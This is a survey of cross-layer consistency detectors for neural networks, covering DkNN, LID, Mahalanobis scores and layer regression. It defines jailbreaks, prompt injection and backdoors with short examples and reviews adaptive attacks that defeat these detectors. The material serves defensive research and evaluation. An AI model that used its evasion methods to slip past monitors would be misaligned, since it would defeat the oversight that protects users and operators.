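# Cross-layer consistency checks for detecting manipulated inputs and anomalous reasoning in neural networks

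## What a cross-layer check is and how detectors are judged

A cross-layer consistency check is a method for detecting when an input has made a neural network go wrong. A network computes its answer in a sequence of stages called layers. The check reads the network's internal state after two or more layers and flags the input if the states are inconsistent with each other or with the pattern that trusted inputs produce. Researchers built the first such checks for image classifiers, and *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) introduced the first well-known example. Later work applied the idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

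Cross-layer checks examine a network's internal layers because its output gives little warning that something is wrong. Papernot and McDaniel point out that a classifier often assigns higher confidence to its wrong answer on a manipulated image than to its right answer on the original. A language model under attack still writes as fluently as usual.

### Layers and hidden states

An image classifier with $L$ layers is a chain of functions. The first takes the pixels and produces a list of numbers, $h_1$. The second takes $h_1$ and produces $h_2$, and so on up to $h_L$, from which the network computes a probability for each class it can output ("panda", "school bus"). Writing $h_0$ for the input itself,

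$$h_\ell = g_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, L.$$

The vectors $h_1$ to $h_L$ are the network's hidden states, also called activations or representations. Training adjusts the parameters of the functions $g_\ell$ over a large collection of labelled examples until the final answers are mostly right. Training does not specify what the middle layers represent, but they tend to represent shapes and colours first, then parts of objects, then the object's class. The hidden states of such a classifier usually differ in length from layer to layer, so we can't simply subtract $h_3$ from $h_7$ to see what changed.

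Language models are built differently, and the difference helps the detector. Nearly all of them are transformers, whose workings Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out component by component. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. Every layer then updates the vector at every position in two steps. The attention step brings in information from that position and earlier ones, so that the vector at the word "it" can pick up something about the noun "it" stands for. The feed-forward step works on each position alone. Both steps add their result to what is already there. In the simplified form that *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives, with attention output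 $a_\ell$ and feed-forward output $f_\ell$,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell.$$

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns $h_L$ into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The model outputs a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The running total that the layers add to is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it and writes to it, and at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) treats the stream as the only channel through which the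 components communicate across layers and positions. A monitor that reads the stream at every layer and position therefore has access to everything that one layer passes to the next, though the monitor's builder may not be able to interpret it.

All the hidden states have the same length, so a detector can subtract one layer's state from the next, or feed a middle layer's state directly into the unembedding to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Adjacent hidden states are similar by construction, because each is the previous state plus an update. Their similarity is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and a useful check has to measure whether the update is typical.

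Many detectors read a model's activations only at the last token of the prompt. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole prompt. It is also where the model predicts the next token. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, which is typical of a small modern model. Reading the last position at every layer gives 131,072 numbers per prompt, which the detector has to reduce to one.

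### What the checks are meant to catch

The literature on these detectors deals mostly with four threats. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines all four in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. For example, an attacker might change the pixels in an image of a stop sign by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the classifier outputs "speed limit".

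A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model do what its developer trained it to refuse. The user might ask the model to play a character who has no rules, then ask the character for instructions the model would otherwise withhold. In some other jailbreaks, an optimisation program appends a string of near-gibberish to the request.

In a prompt injection, the hostile text is in material the model has to process. For example, an assistant summarising a user's inbox reads a message containing the line "forward the last ten emails to this address" and forwards them. The taxonomy calls this case indirect prompt injection, because the attacker is a third party and the person harmed is often the user.

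A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when a trigger is present. For example, an attacker might add pictures of various road signs to a classifier's training data, each with a small white square in the corner and the label "speed limit". The trained classifier labels ordinary signs correctly but labels anything with the square as a speed limit sign. Language models can have backdoors too, for instance when someone publishes a fine-tuned version that behaves well until a certain phrase appears in the input.

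Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and backdoors pose different problems for a detector. A doctored stop sign still has a true class, and the early layers may retain traces of it. A jailbroken model may represent a harmful request accurately in its hidden states and still comply, so the detector may have no misclassification to find. With a backdoor, the detector has to learn what is normal from a network that an attacker has already tampered with. This can work only if the trusted examples don't contain the trigger and the planted behaviour stays dormant without it.

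### From layer scores to an alarm

The detectors vary, but they share a basic structure. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) describes it for image classifiers. *SALLIE* (2026), which detects jailbreaks and prompt injections, follows much the same steps: it extracts hidden states, scores each layer and applies a threshold to a combined score.

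The detector first computes a layer score $s_\ell(x)$ for the input $x$ at each layer $\ell$ it reads, where a larger score means more anomalous. In a classifier, it usually helps to make this score depend on the predicted class. A hidden state that would be normal for a bus is suspicious if the network classifies the image as a panda, and a score that pools all the classes would miss it.

Raw scores from different layers are not comparable, since one layer's may run from 0 to 1 and another's into the hundreds. So the detector rescales them, for example by subtracting the layer's average on trusted inputs and dividing by its standard deviation. Call the result $\tilde s_\ell(x)$. A combining rule $A$ then produces the aggregate score, and a threshold $\tau$ turns the score into a decision:

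$$S(x) = A\big(\tilde s_1(x), \dots, \tilde s_L(x)\big), \qquad \text{alarm if } S(x) > \tau.$$

The choice of $A$ can change which input looks more suspicious. Suppose a network has four layers, and one input has rescaled scores of 0.5, 0.3, 3.8 and 0.4 while another has 1.6, 1.7, 1.5 and 1.6. If $A$ is the maximum, the first input scores higher (3.8 against 1.7), but if $A$ is the average, the second does (1.6 against 1.25). The maximum suits attacks that cause a large anomaly in one layer, and the average suits attacks that cause small anomalies in every layer, but the defender seldom knows in advance which kind to expect. Some detectors learn a weight for each layer from examples of known attacks. Raghuram and colleagues argue that these detectors often generalise poorly to attacks that were not among the examples, and they prefer rules that need only clean data.

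The defender sets the threshold $\tau$ using the calibration set, which consists of trusted examples kept apart from training. The defender picks a tolerable false-alarm rate, $\alpha$, scores every example in the set, and places $\tau$ so that a share $\alpha$ of the scores lies above it. With 200 examples and $\alpha$ at 5%, ten scores lie above $\tau$.

### What has to agree with what

The original idea behind cross-layer checks is that a manipulated input's misclassification must arise at some layer inside the network. If an attacker alters a picture of a panda so that the network classifies it as a school bus, the input, treated as layer zero, is still a panda, but the output is a bus. Papernot and McDaniel reason that at least one layer in between must have turned a representation that belonged with pandas into one closer to buses. A detector that monitors the intermediate layers may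 catch such an input because it resembles one class in the early layers and another in the late ones.

The panda argument is close to a matter of logic, but it shows only that a crossing exists, which is not enough for a detector. A small perturbation can grow a little at each layer, so the crossing need not include any single step that looks odd. A blurred photograph that the network misreads also starts on one side and finishes on the other, without any manipulation. Jailbreaks may have no wrong class to cross into. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) is based on a different premise, the empirical conjecture that hidden states change smoothly from layer to layer on clean inputs and jump when an input diverts the model towards misbehaviour.

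Detectors also differ in what they check for agreement. The oldest approach finds the training images whose hidden states at a given layer are nearest to the new input's, then checks whether their labels match the network's answer. Alternatively, the defender can train a small model to predict one layer's hidden state from another's, which requires no outside examples at run time. The model predicts well on trusted inputs, so the detector flags an input when the prediction error is large.

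A detector can also compare the answers read from several layers. In an image classifier, this requires attaching a small extra classifier to a middle layer, while in a language model the existing unembedding can be used. A looser variant measures how certain the intermediate predictions are instead of comparing the answers. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) computes the entropy of the next-token prediction at intermediate layers and tracks it token by token through the prompt. Entropy here measures how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary.

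The most general requirement is that the whole computation match its own normal pattern, even if the layers don't agree with one another in content. The detector records some quantity at every layer and learns what the full profile looks like on ordinary inputs. *SoK* (2025) condenses each prompt into $L-1$ numbers that capture how smoothly the representation passes from each layer to the next, and gives them to a small classifier. That classifier learns from both harmless and adversarial prompts, whereas Min and colleagues calibrate on clean prompts alone. Such a detector makes the fewest assumptions about what an attack looks like, so it reacts to anything unusual, whether harmful or not.

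### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector can err in two directions, and a table of counts shows both. The figures here are invented.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. A detector that flags 90 of 100 attacks and 100 of 10,000 harmless inputs has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. More than half of its 190 alarms are false because harmless inputs are so much more common than attacks. On a service that handles a million harmless prompts a day, a 1% false positive rate means 10,000 wrongly flagged prompts.

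Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input. For example, if two attacks score 9 and 4, and three harmless inputs score 1, 2 and 5, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

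A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. If every attack scores higher than 95% of the harmless inputs but lower than the other 5%, the AUROC is 0.95. A defender who can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1% must set the threshold within that top 5%, above every attack, and so will catch none. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that evaluations should report the detection rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, separately for each family of attacks, because a good average can hide a family that the detector misses.

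They also warn that the threshold keeps its intended false positive rate only on inputs that resemble the calibration set. If a developer calibrates on well-formed instructions and the public then types half-sentences, pasted code and a mix of languages, the real rate may be quite different. The developer can find out only by measuring it on a separate sample of realistic traffic.

### What the attacker knows

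All these figures depend on who produced the attacks. In a static attack the attacker pays no attention to the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues, for example, include jailbreaks in which they attach already published adversarial suffixes to new requests without optimising them again. An adaptive attack, in the definition that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives, is one that the attacker constructs after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. For a doctored image $x'$ made from an original $x$, the two can share one formula:

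$$\text{minimise } J(x') + \lambda\, S(x') \quad \text{subject to } D(x, x') \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $J$ is small when the network gives the answer the attacker wants, $S$ is the detector's aggregate score, and $D$ measures how far the image is from the original. A static attacker sets $\lambda$ to zero, while an adaptive attacker makes it positive and searches for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. *Learning to Verify* (2026) notes that detectors may look effective against fixed attacks but fail once the attacker's objective includes their score.

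Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that tests against static attacks are necessary but of very limited use. Developers claim that their defence stops every attack within stated limits, but existing attacks were tuned against older defences. Even an adaptive test, which uses an attack designed for the defence, can mislead if the search for a successful input fails for technical reasons. For example, some defences garble the gradients that the attacker uses to decide how to change the input, so the attack stalls even though plenty of successful inputs exist.

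They also assume that the attacker knows the defence's design, an assumption cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A detector that makes a new random choice of layers to read for each input would have such a secret. A fixed list of layers is a worse secret if an attacker can work it out from the detector's responses to many queries.

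Access is separate from adaptation. An attacker with white-box access has the full system, including its parameters, and can compute gradients through it, while one with black-box access can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. There are many levels of access in between. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to that model but may know nothing about the detector a company has added to its own copy. A customer of a closed chatbot sees only text, but can guess that a detector exists, reword each blocked prompt and try again.

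## Comparing each layer with its nearest training examples

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN) finds the training images nearest to an input at every layer of a classifier and checks their labels against the classifier's answer. Papernot and McDaniel designed it to replace the last step of a trained classifier, so it outputs its own choice of class, along with a score that can be used to flag suspicious inputs. The network needs no retraining.

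### From neighbours to credibility

The defender runs every training image through the trained network and stores its hidden state at each layer, together with its label. This is easy for a benchmark of 60,000 small images, but storage grows with the amount of data and the number of layers. The defender then computes the hidden states of a new image $x$ and finds the $k$ closest stored states at each layer. Papernot and McDaniel measure closeness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. A hidden state in an early layer can contain tens of thousands of numbers, so they speed up the search with locality-sensitive hashing. This sorts vectors into buckets where similar ones tend to land together, and only the new image's bucket is searched.

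Each layer yields a list of $k$ labels, $\Omega_\ell(x)$. The nonconformity of a candidate class $c$ is the number of labels, over all the layers, that differ from $c$:

$$a(x,c)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\{\,y\in\Omega_\ell(x): y\neq c\,\}\big|.$$

A count means little until the defender knows what counts ordinary images get. So the defender computes the nonconformity of every calibration image with its true label and collects the results in a set $A$. The p-value of class $c$ is the share of calibration images that did at least as badly:

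$$p_c(x)=\frac{|\{\,a'\in A: a'\ge a(x,c)\,\}|}{|A|}.$$

DkNN outputs the class with the largest p-value. Papernot and McDaniel call that p-value the prediction's credibility, and they define confidence as one minus the second-largest p-value.

Suppose a network has four layers, $k$ is 75 and the calibration set has 750 images. For a doctored image of a panda and the candidate class "bus", 60 neighbours have a different label at the first layer, 20 at the second, 5 at the third and none at the fourth. The nonconformity is therefore 85 out of 300. If 30 calibration images score 85 or more, the p-value is 30/750, or 0.04. Every other class has a nonconformity of at least 215, because the neighbours labelled "bus" (15, 55, 70 and 75 at the four layers) all count against it. If no calibration image scores that high, DkNN outputs "bus" with a confidence of 1, because the training data rule out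 the other classes, and a credibility of only 0.04, because they give "bus" little support.

The p-value comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that can turn any measure of strangeness into a p-value. The method guarantees that if a new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its true class will get a p-value below 0.05 at most about 5% of the time. Credibility is never lower than the true class's p-value, so a defender who flags every image with a credibility below 0.05 can expect a false positive rate of at most about 5%. The guarantee doesn't cover how many attacks the defender will catch, because attackers choose images that don't come from that distribution.

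Adding up the layers' disagreements also discards information about how they are distributed. Disagreements of 60, 20, 5 and 0 have the same total, 85, as disagreements of 22, 21, 21 and 21. The first set looks like an image crossing from one class to another, which is the pattern that motivated the method, while the second looks like an image that is slightly ambiguous at every layer. An input can also pass the check when one layer disagrees completely, as long as the other layers agree.

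### The original tests

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN) and German traffic signs in 43 classes (GTSRB). They used 75 neighbours per layer and calibration sets of 750 images, or 850 for the traffic signs. Replacing the network's usual last step with the neighbour count hardly changed accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB.

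They then tested the networks on images from none of the classes and on familiar images rotated by 45 degrees. For pictures of letters, the MNIST network assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 33%, while DkNN's average credibility was 6%. For rotated digits, the figures were 31% and 9%. The SVHN network's average probability for photographs of animals and vehicles was 52%, while DkNN's average credibility was 15%. For rotated house numbers, the figures were 33% and 18%. When DkNN's prediction had high credibility but differed from a test image's official label, the label was often wrong or the image ambiguous.

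The adversarial examples came from three existing static attacks. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel in one step, in the direction that most increases the network's error. The basic iterative method takes many smaller steps of the same kind. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a misclassification. The table gives accuracy on the attacked images for the network alone and for the network with DkNN.

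| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 27.1% → 54.9% | 9.3% → 28.6% | 12.3% → 22.3% |
| Basic iterative | 0.7% → 16.8% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 6.5% → 13.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% → 94.4% | 4.7% → 80.5% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

DkNN recovered the right class most often against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the most refined of the three, probably because this attack stops as soon as it succeeds. An image that has barely crossed into the wrong class keeps many neighbours from its original class, and Papernot and McDaniel found fewer neighbours supporting the wrong answer for this attack than for the others. The basic iterative method continues past the boundary, and they suspect that its images pick up real characteristics of the wrong class. DkNN still misclassified most of those images, though usually with low credibility.

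Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack. Their attacker knows the training set and picks an image from another class whose first-layer hidden state is close to that of the image under attack. The attacker then alters the image under attack until the two first-layer states nearly match, expecting the later layers' states to become similar too. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this changed DkNN's answer for 19.6% of MNIST images when each pixel could change by up to 0.3, and for 70.0% of SVHN images when the limit was 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel noted that many of the successful images looked ambiguous to a person or had turned into the wrong digit, which they took as a sign that beating DkNN often requires changing what the image shows. But 70% is a high failure rate for a defence, even though the attack aimed at only one layer.

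### Attacking all the layers at once

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, built a stronger attack. Their attacker knows the network's parameters, the training set, the calibration set and the value of $k$. Gradient descent can't optimise the neighbour count directly, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the same stored images among the $k$ nearest. The count then stays the same, so its gradient is zero.

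They replace this hard vote with a smooth one. At each layer they fix a radius $\eta_\ell$, the average distance from a training image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and treat a stored image as a voter if it lies within that radius. A sigmoid function, $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-4t})$, then approximates the jump at the edge. It is about 0.02 for an image one unit inside the radius, 0.5 at the edge and about 0.98 one unit outside. The attacker picks $m$ training images $x_1,\dots,x_m$ from the wrong class and looks for a change $\delta$ that brings them inside the radius at as many layers as possible:

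$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sigma\big(\lVert h_\ell(x_i)-h_\ell(x+\delta)\rVert_2-\eta_\ell\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

The constraint is that no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. In the experiments, $m$ was 75, and the chosen images were the ones from the wrong class closest to the target at the first layer. Every layer's hidden state depends on the same pixels, so a single gradient can give a pixel change that works for all the layers together.

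Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt DkNN for MNIST, where it classified 98.83% of clean images correctly. With pixel changes of up to 0.2, their attack cut accuracy to 17.44%, while Papernot and McDaniel's first-layer attack left it at 88.91%. With changes of up to 0.3, their attack cut accuracy to zero. The earlier adaptive test had also allowed changes of that size but succeeded on fewer than one MNIST image in five, so its low success rate was due more to a weak attack than to a strong defence.

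The adversarial images also suggest that an attacker doesn't have to change what the image shows. A few did change their apparent class, such as a 4 whose top had closed until it resembled a 9. But when the attack limited the change to each pixel, it usually spread a faint disturbance over the whole image and left the digit recognisable. At the first layer, most of the neighbours generally still came from the correct class. This was evidence of manipulation, but the neighbours at the later layers outweighed it. With four layers and 75 neighbours at each, even a first layer where no neighbour matches the predicted class adds only 75 to the nonconformity, less than the 85 in the example above.

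A defender could still ignore DkNN's choice of class and use low credibility as an alarm. Most of the attacks had a credibility below 0.1, but with the threshold set there, 28% of the adversarial images with pixel changes of up to 0.2 still passed, as did 43% of those with changes of up to 0.3. The threshold also cut accuracy on clean images to 91.15%. A loss of this size is expected, because a credibility threshold of 0.1 can reject up to about a tenth of ordinary inputs. Sitawarin and Wagner also had not tried to make credibility high. When they limited the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel, and allowed a fairly large total, accuracy fell to 0.59% and the successful attacks had an average credibility of 0.38, compared with 0.66 for clean images.

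They still thought DkNN was a promising way to make networks more robust and explain their predictions, and they judged credibility a more robust warning sign than the network's own probabilities. They suggested testing the method on larger images and deeper networks, choosing which layers to use, and pruning. They also noted that SVHN and GTSRB contain more ordinary images with low credibility than MNIST does, so a credibility threshold would reject even more ordinary images there.

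*AdvKNN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gets around the missing gradient in another way. It trains a small network to predict the distribution of labels among a hidden state's nearest neighbours, and the attacker computes gradients through that network. Using the basic iterative method with Papernot and McDaniel's original settings, this attack reduced DkNN's accuracy to about 6% on MNIST and about 10% on SVHN, compared with 16.8% and 17.9% for the same method without the added network. The MNIST attacks reached an average credibility of 0.46, against 0.10 for Sitawarin and Wagner's attack with a per-pixel limit of 0.2, and changed the images slightly less in total. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, since in one test a threshold of 0.5 caught 71% of the attacks but also rejected 48% of the clean images.

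### Measuring the neighbourhood instead of its labels

Other detectors from the same period kept the comparison with training data at each layer but ignored the neighbours' labels. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, looked at how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet of points, doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours, while in a solid block it takes in eight times as many. The growth rate therefore reveals the local dimension of the data. Ordinary images occupy a surface of fairly low dimension inside the space of all possible hidden states. Ma and colleagues reasoned that an adversarial example lies just off that surface and has neighbours from several parts of it, so its local dimension should look higher. If $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest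 neighbour, their estimate of the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is

$$\text{LID estimate}=\frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1)+\ln(r_k/r_2)+\dots+\ln(r_k/r_k)}.$$

With $k=2$, neighbours at distances 0.5 and 1 give an estimate of about 2.9, and neighbours at 0.9 and 1 give about 19. The detector makes one estimate per layer, using random batches of only 100 training images, and a logistic regression trained on known attacks weighs the layers. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the detector had an AUROC of 0.99 on MNIST, 0.99 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 0.98 on SVHN. Against the simple fast gradient attack on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was only 0.82. In the CIFAR-10 network, the estimates began to separate attacks from ordinary images only in the last few layers.

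Ma and colleagues presented LID mainly as a way to study adversarial examples, but they also tested it against an attack designed to lower the LID score at one layer. When the detector used every layer, the attack failed on all 1,000 images from each dataset. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* attributed the failure to the attack's search method. An image's nearest neighbours change as the image changes, so moving towards the current neighbours does not reliably lead to a low score.

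A static attack was enough to defeat the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes adversarial examples that push the network to high confidence in the wrong class instead of stopping at the decision boundary. These examples cut the classifier's accuracy to 2% with pixel changes of at most 0.015. The LID detector passed 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unmodified images, so it could barely tell the two apart. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that LID was also ineffective when the attacker made the adversarial examples on a different network and transferred them.

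Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, dispensed with the neighbour search. At each layer they summarise the training images of class $c$ by their average hidden state $\mu_{\ell,c}$, and they describe the spread around those averages with a covariance matrix $\Sigma_\ell$ that all the classes share. The layer score is the Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

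$$d_\ell(x)=\min_{c}\,\big(h_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big)^{\top}\Sigma_\ell^{-1}\big(h_\ell(x)-\mu_{\ell,c}\big).$$

This distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 3 adds 9 to the score when the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.09 when it is 10. As with LID, a logistic regression sets each layer's weight.

The formula finds the closest class separately at each layer, without checking that it is the same class across layers. The detector can therefore catch hidden states that are unusual for every class, but not layers that disagree with one another. For example, a manipulated panda image would score as normal at every layer if it looked like a typical panda in the early layers and a typical bus in the late ones.

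Lee and colleagues' detector beat LID in most of their comparisons. On a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC against the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0.82 to 0.96. They also measured how much the extra layers contribute by testing whether the detector could flag images of house numbers, which the same network had not been trained on. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 54.5% of them using the last layer alone and 91.5% using all the layers. Shifting each image slightly towards its closest class before detection helped about as much as adding layers, raising the last layer's figure to 92.3%. Combining the two techniques raised it to 96.4%.

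These results depended on examples of what the detector was supposed to catch. Lee and colleagues' detector caught 96.4% of house numbers when they tuned its settings on house numbers, but 75.8% when they tuned them on fast gradient attacks. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the same change reduced detection of house numbers from 91.9% to 41.9%. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) removed the need for such examples. It converts each layer's distance into a p-value using only ordinary images and combines the layers with Fisher's statistic, $-2\sum_\ell \ln p_\ell$. With four layers, p-values of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001 give about 18, and so do four p-values of 0.1, so the rule can respond either to one extreme layer or to several mildly unusual ones. It improved the Mahalanobis detector's results by 2.82% while keeping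 the false positive rate at its intended level.

The Mahalanobis score is easier for an attacker to evade than a neighbour count because it already has a usable gradient. Lee and colleagues use that gradient when they nudge each image. An attacker could add the score directly to the attack's objective without first building a smooth substitute.

Abusnaina and colleagues (2021) detect adversarial images with latent neighbourhood graphs. Their detector links a new image to nearby reference images in a graph, based on the distances between their hidden states, and a second neural network trained on such graphs classifies the image as clean or adversarial. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) objects that the reference set has to include adversarial examples, so the detector generalises poorly to attacks it hasn't seen. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC against projected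 gradient descent, a strong iterative attack, was 0.91 when its training had included that attack and 0.63 when it hadn't. The paper adds that an attacker who knows the detection strategy can bypass both this detector and DkNN.

They also retested the older detectors against static attacks on a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network. DkNN's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.62, close to chance, but it was 0.69 to 0.89 on ImageNet's larger photographs. LID scored 0.56 against the Carlini-Wagner attack even when its training had included that attack. It had scored 0.99 on Ma and colleagues' 12-layer network and 0.82 on Lee and colleagues' 34-layer one. Depth may not be the cause, because the tests differed in other ways too, but a result on one small network was clearly a poor predictor of results on other networks.

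The detector proposed by He and colleagues needs no stored training images. It makes 50 altered copies of the input by flipping, cropping and recolouring it, and uses a separately trained network to check that the copies get similar representations and the same label as the original. It reached an AUROC of about 0.99 against the static attacks on CIFAR-10. At a false positive rate of 5%, the classifier and detector together withstood 88% of attempts by an adaptive attack designed for detectors when each pixel could change by up to 0.01, but only 14% when the limit was about 0.03.

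### Neighbours as explanations, and the method on text

DkNN can also show a person why a network gave its answer. Papernot and McDaniel looked at a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football. A widely used image classifier had labelled the photograph "basketball". In the last hidden layer, the nearest training images with that label showed basketball players, often with a similar ball in the air. When they cropped the ball out of the photograph, the answer changed to "racket" and the nearest images showed tennis players in white on green courts. This suggested that the ball had contributed to the original mistake.

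Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) applied the method to text for this purpose in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*. They first reduced each layer's output to a fixed-size vector, because sentences vary in length, and then looked up 75 neighbours per layer as before. On six tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive, accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the ordinary classifier's.

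They then deleted one word at a time and recorded how far the share of neighbours supporting the answer fell. In reviews averaging about 20 words, this method marked an average of 3.65 words as important, compared with 5.79 when they tracked the network's own probability. The neighbour method also handled context better. They built 66 positive examples containing phrases like "terribly impressive" and ranked the words in each from most negative to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.68, close to the most negative, when they tracked the network's probability, and 7.9 when they used the neighbour method.

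Wallace and colleagues repeated the argument that an attacker would struggle to change the neighbours at every layer, but their experiments concerned explanations and included no attacks. All six tasks also have a short list of possible answers, which serve as labels. A chatbot's replies have no such labels, so a defender would have to choose some before counting disagreeing neighbours in a language model.

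## Predicting one layer from another

A detector needs no labels or stored training images if it learns how a network's hidden states at different depths normally relate. The defender trains small models on clean inputs to capture that relation, and the detector flags any input that does not fit it. In most image classifiers, this training replaces the simple subtraction that is possible in a language model.

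Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced an early version of this approach, neural-network invariant checking, in *NIC*. (This is a different Ma from the one behind LID.) An invariant here is a statistical regularity that holds on clean inputs. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) explains that NIC monitors two channels through which an attack can act: the distribution of activation values within a layer, and provenance, which is the way activity in one layer determines which neurons become active in the next. NIC has one model for each hidden layer's values and one for each adjacent pair of hidden layers, so a network with $R$ hidden layers needs $2R-1$ models. A further model, trained only on clean data, combines their outputs into one decision.

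*Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) reports that NIC has a detection rate of 92% to 100% on many networks. That range alone doesn't show how many clean images NIC rejects, or how well it would detect inputs optimised against all its invariants together. No independent group appears to have published such an attack, but this is only weak evidence that NIC would withstand one.

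*NeuroTrace* (2026) also uses provenance, but represents the network's computation as a graph and trains a detector on examples of attacks. It found that the signal carried over between attack families on both image and malware classifiers. Its tests did not include an attacker who tries to fool the classifier and the detector at once.

### Layer regression

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, need only one extra model. Their method, layer regression, trains a small neural network $m$ on clean images to predict the classifier's last hidden state from a few earlier ones. The prediction error is the anomaly score:

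$$S(x)=\frac{1}{D_L}\big\lVert m(v(x))-h_L(x)\big\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $v(x)$ is made up of slices of three earlier hidden states, joined end to end, and $D_L$ is the length of $h_L$.

Every such attack has to make a small change to the input that causes a large change in the output. Mumcu and Yilmaz therefore conjecture that an attack changes the last layer's output more than the first layer's. The early hidden states of a doctored panda image are still close to those of the original, so a stable predictor gives nearly the same last state for both images. Suppose it predicts (4, 1) for both. If the original's last state is (4.2, 0.8), the score is 0.04. If the doctored image's last state is (1, 5), the score is 12.5.

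This works only because the predictor is a rough approximation of the classifier's later layers. Those layers compute the last state exactly from the early ones, for manipulated and clean images alike, so a perfect copy of them would never flag an image. The predictor has to learn the relation that holds on ordinary images without learning the sensitivity that the attack exploits. An earlier version of the paper, *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024), presented the claim about first and last layers as a theorem. The published version presents it as a conjecture, supported by measurements on one network under one attack.

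Choosing the input layers involves a tradeoff. A layer near the end predicts the last state easily, but the attack has already changed that layer. The attack has hardly changed the first layer, which is a poor predictor of the last state because many layers separate them. Mumcu and Yilmaz compared four choices of input layers on DeiT, a transformer image classifier, using CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC for detecting projected gradient descent (PGD) and PIF, an attack that perturbs the image in patches.

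| Attention layers used as input | PGD | PIF |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 5th, 6th and 7th | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 8th, 13th and 17th | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Last | 0.57 | 0.52 |

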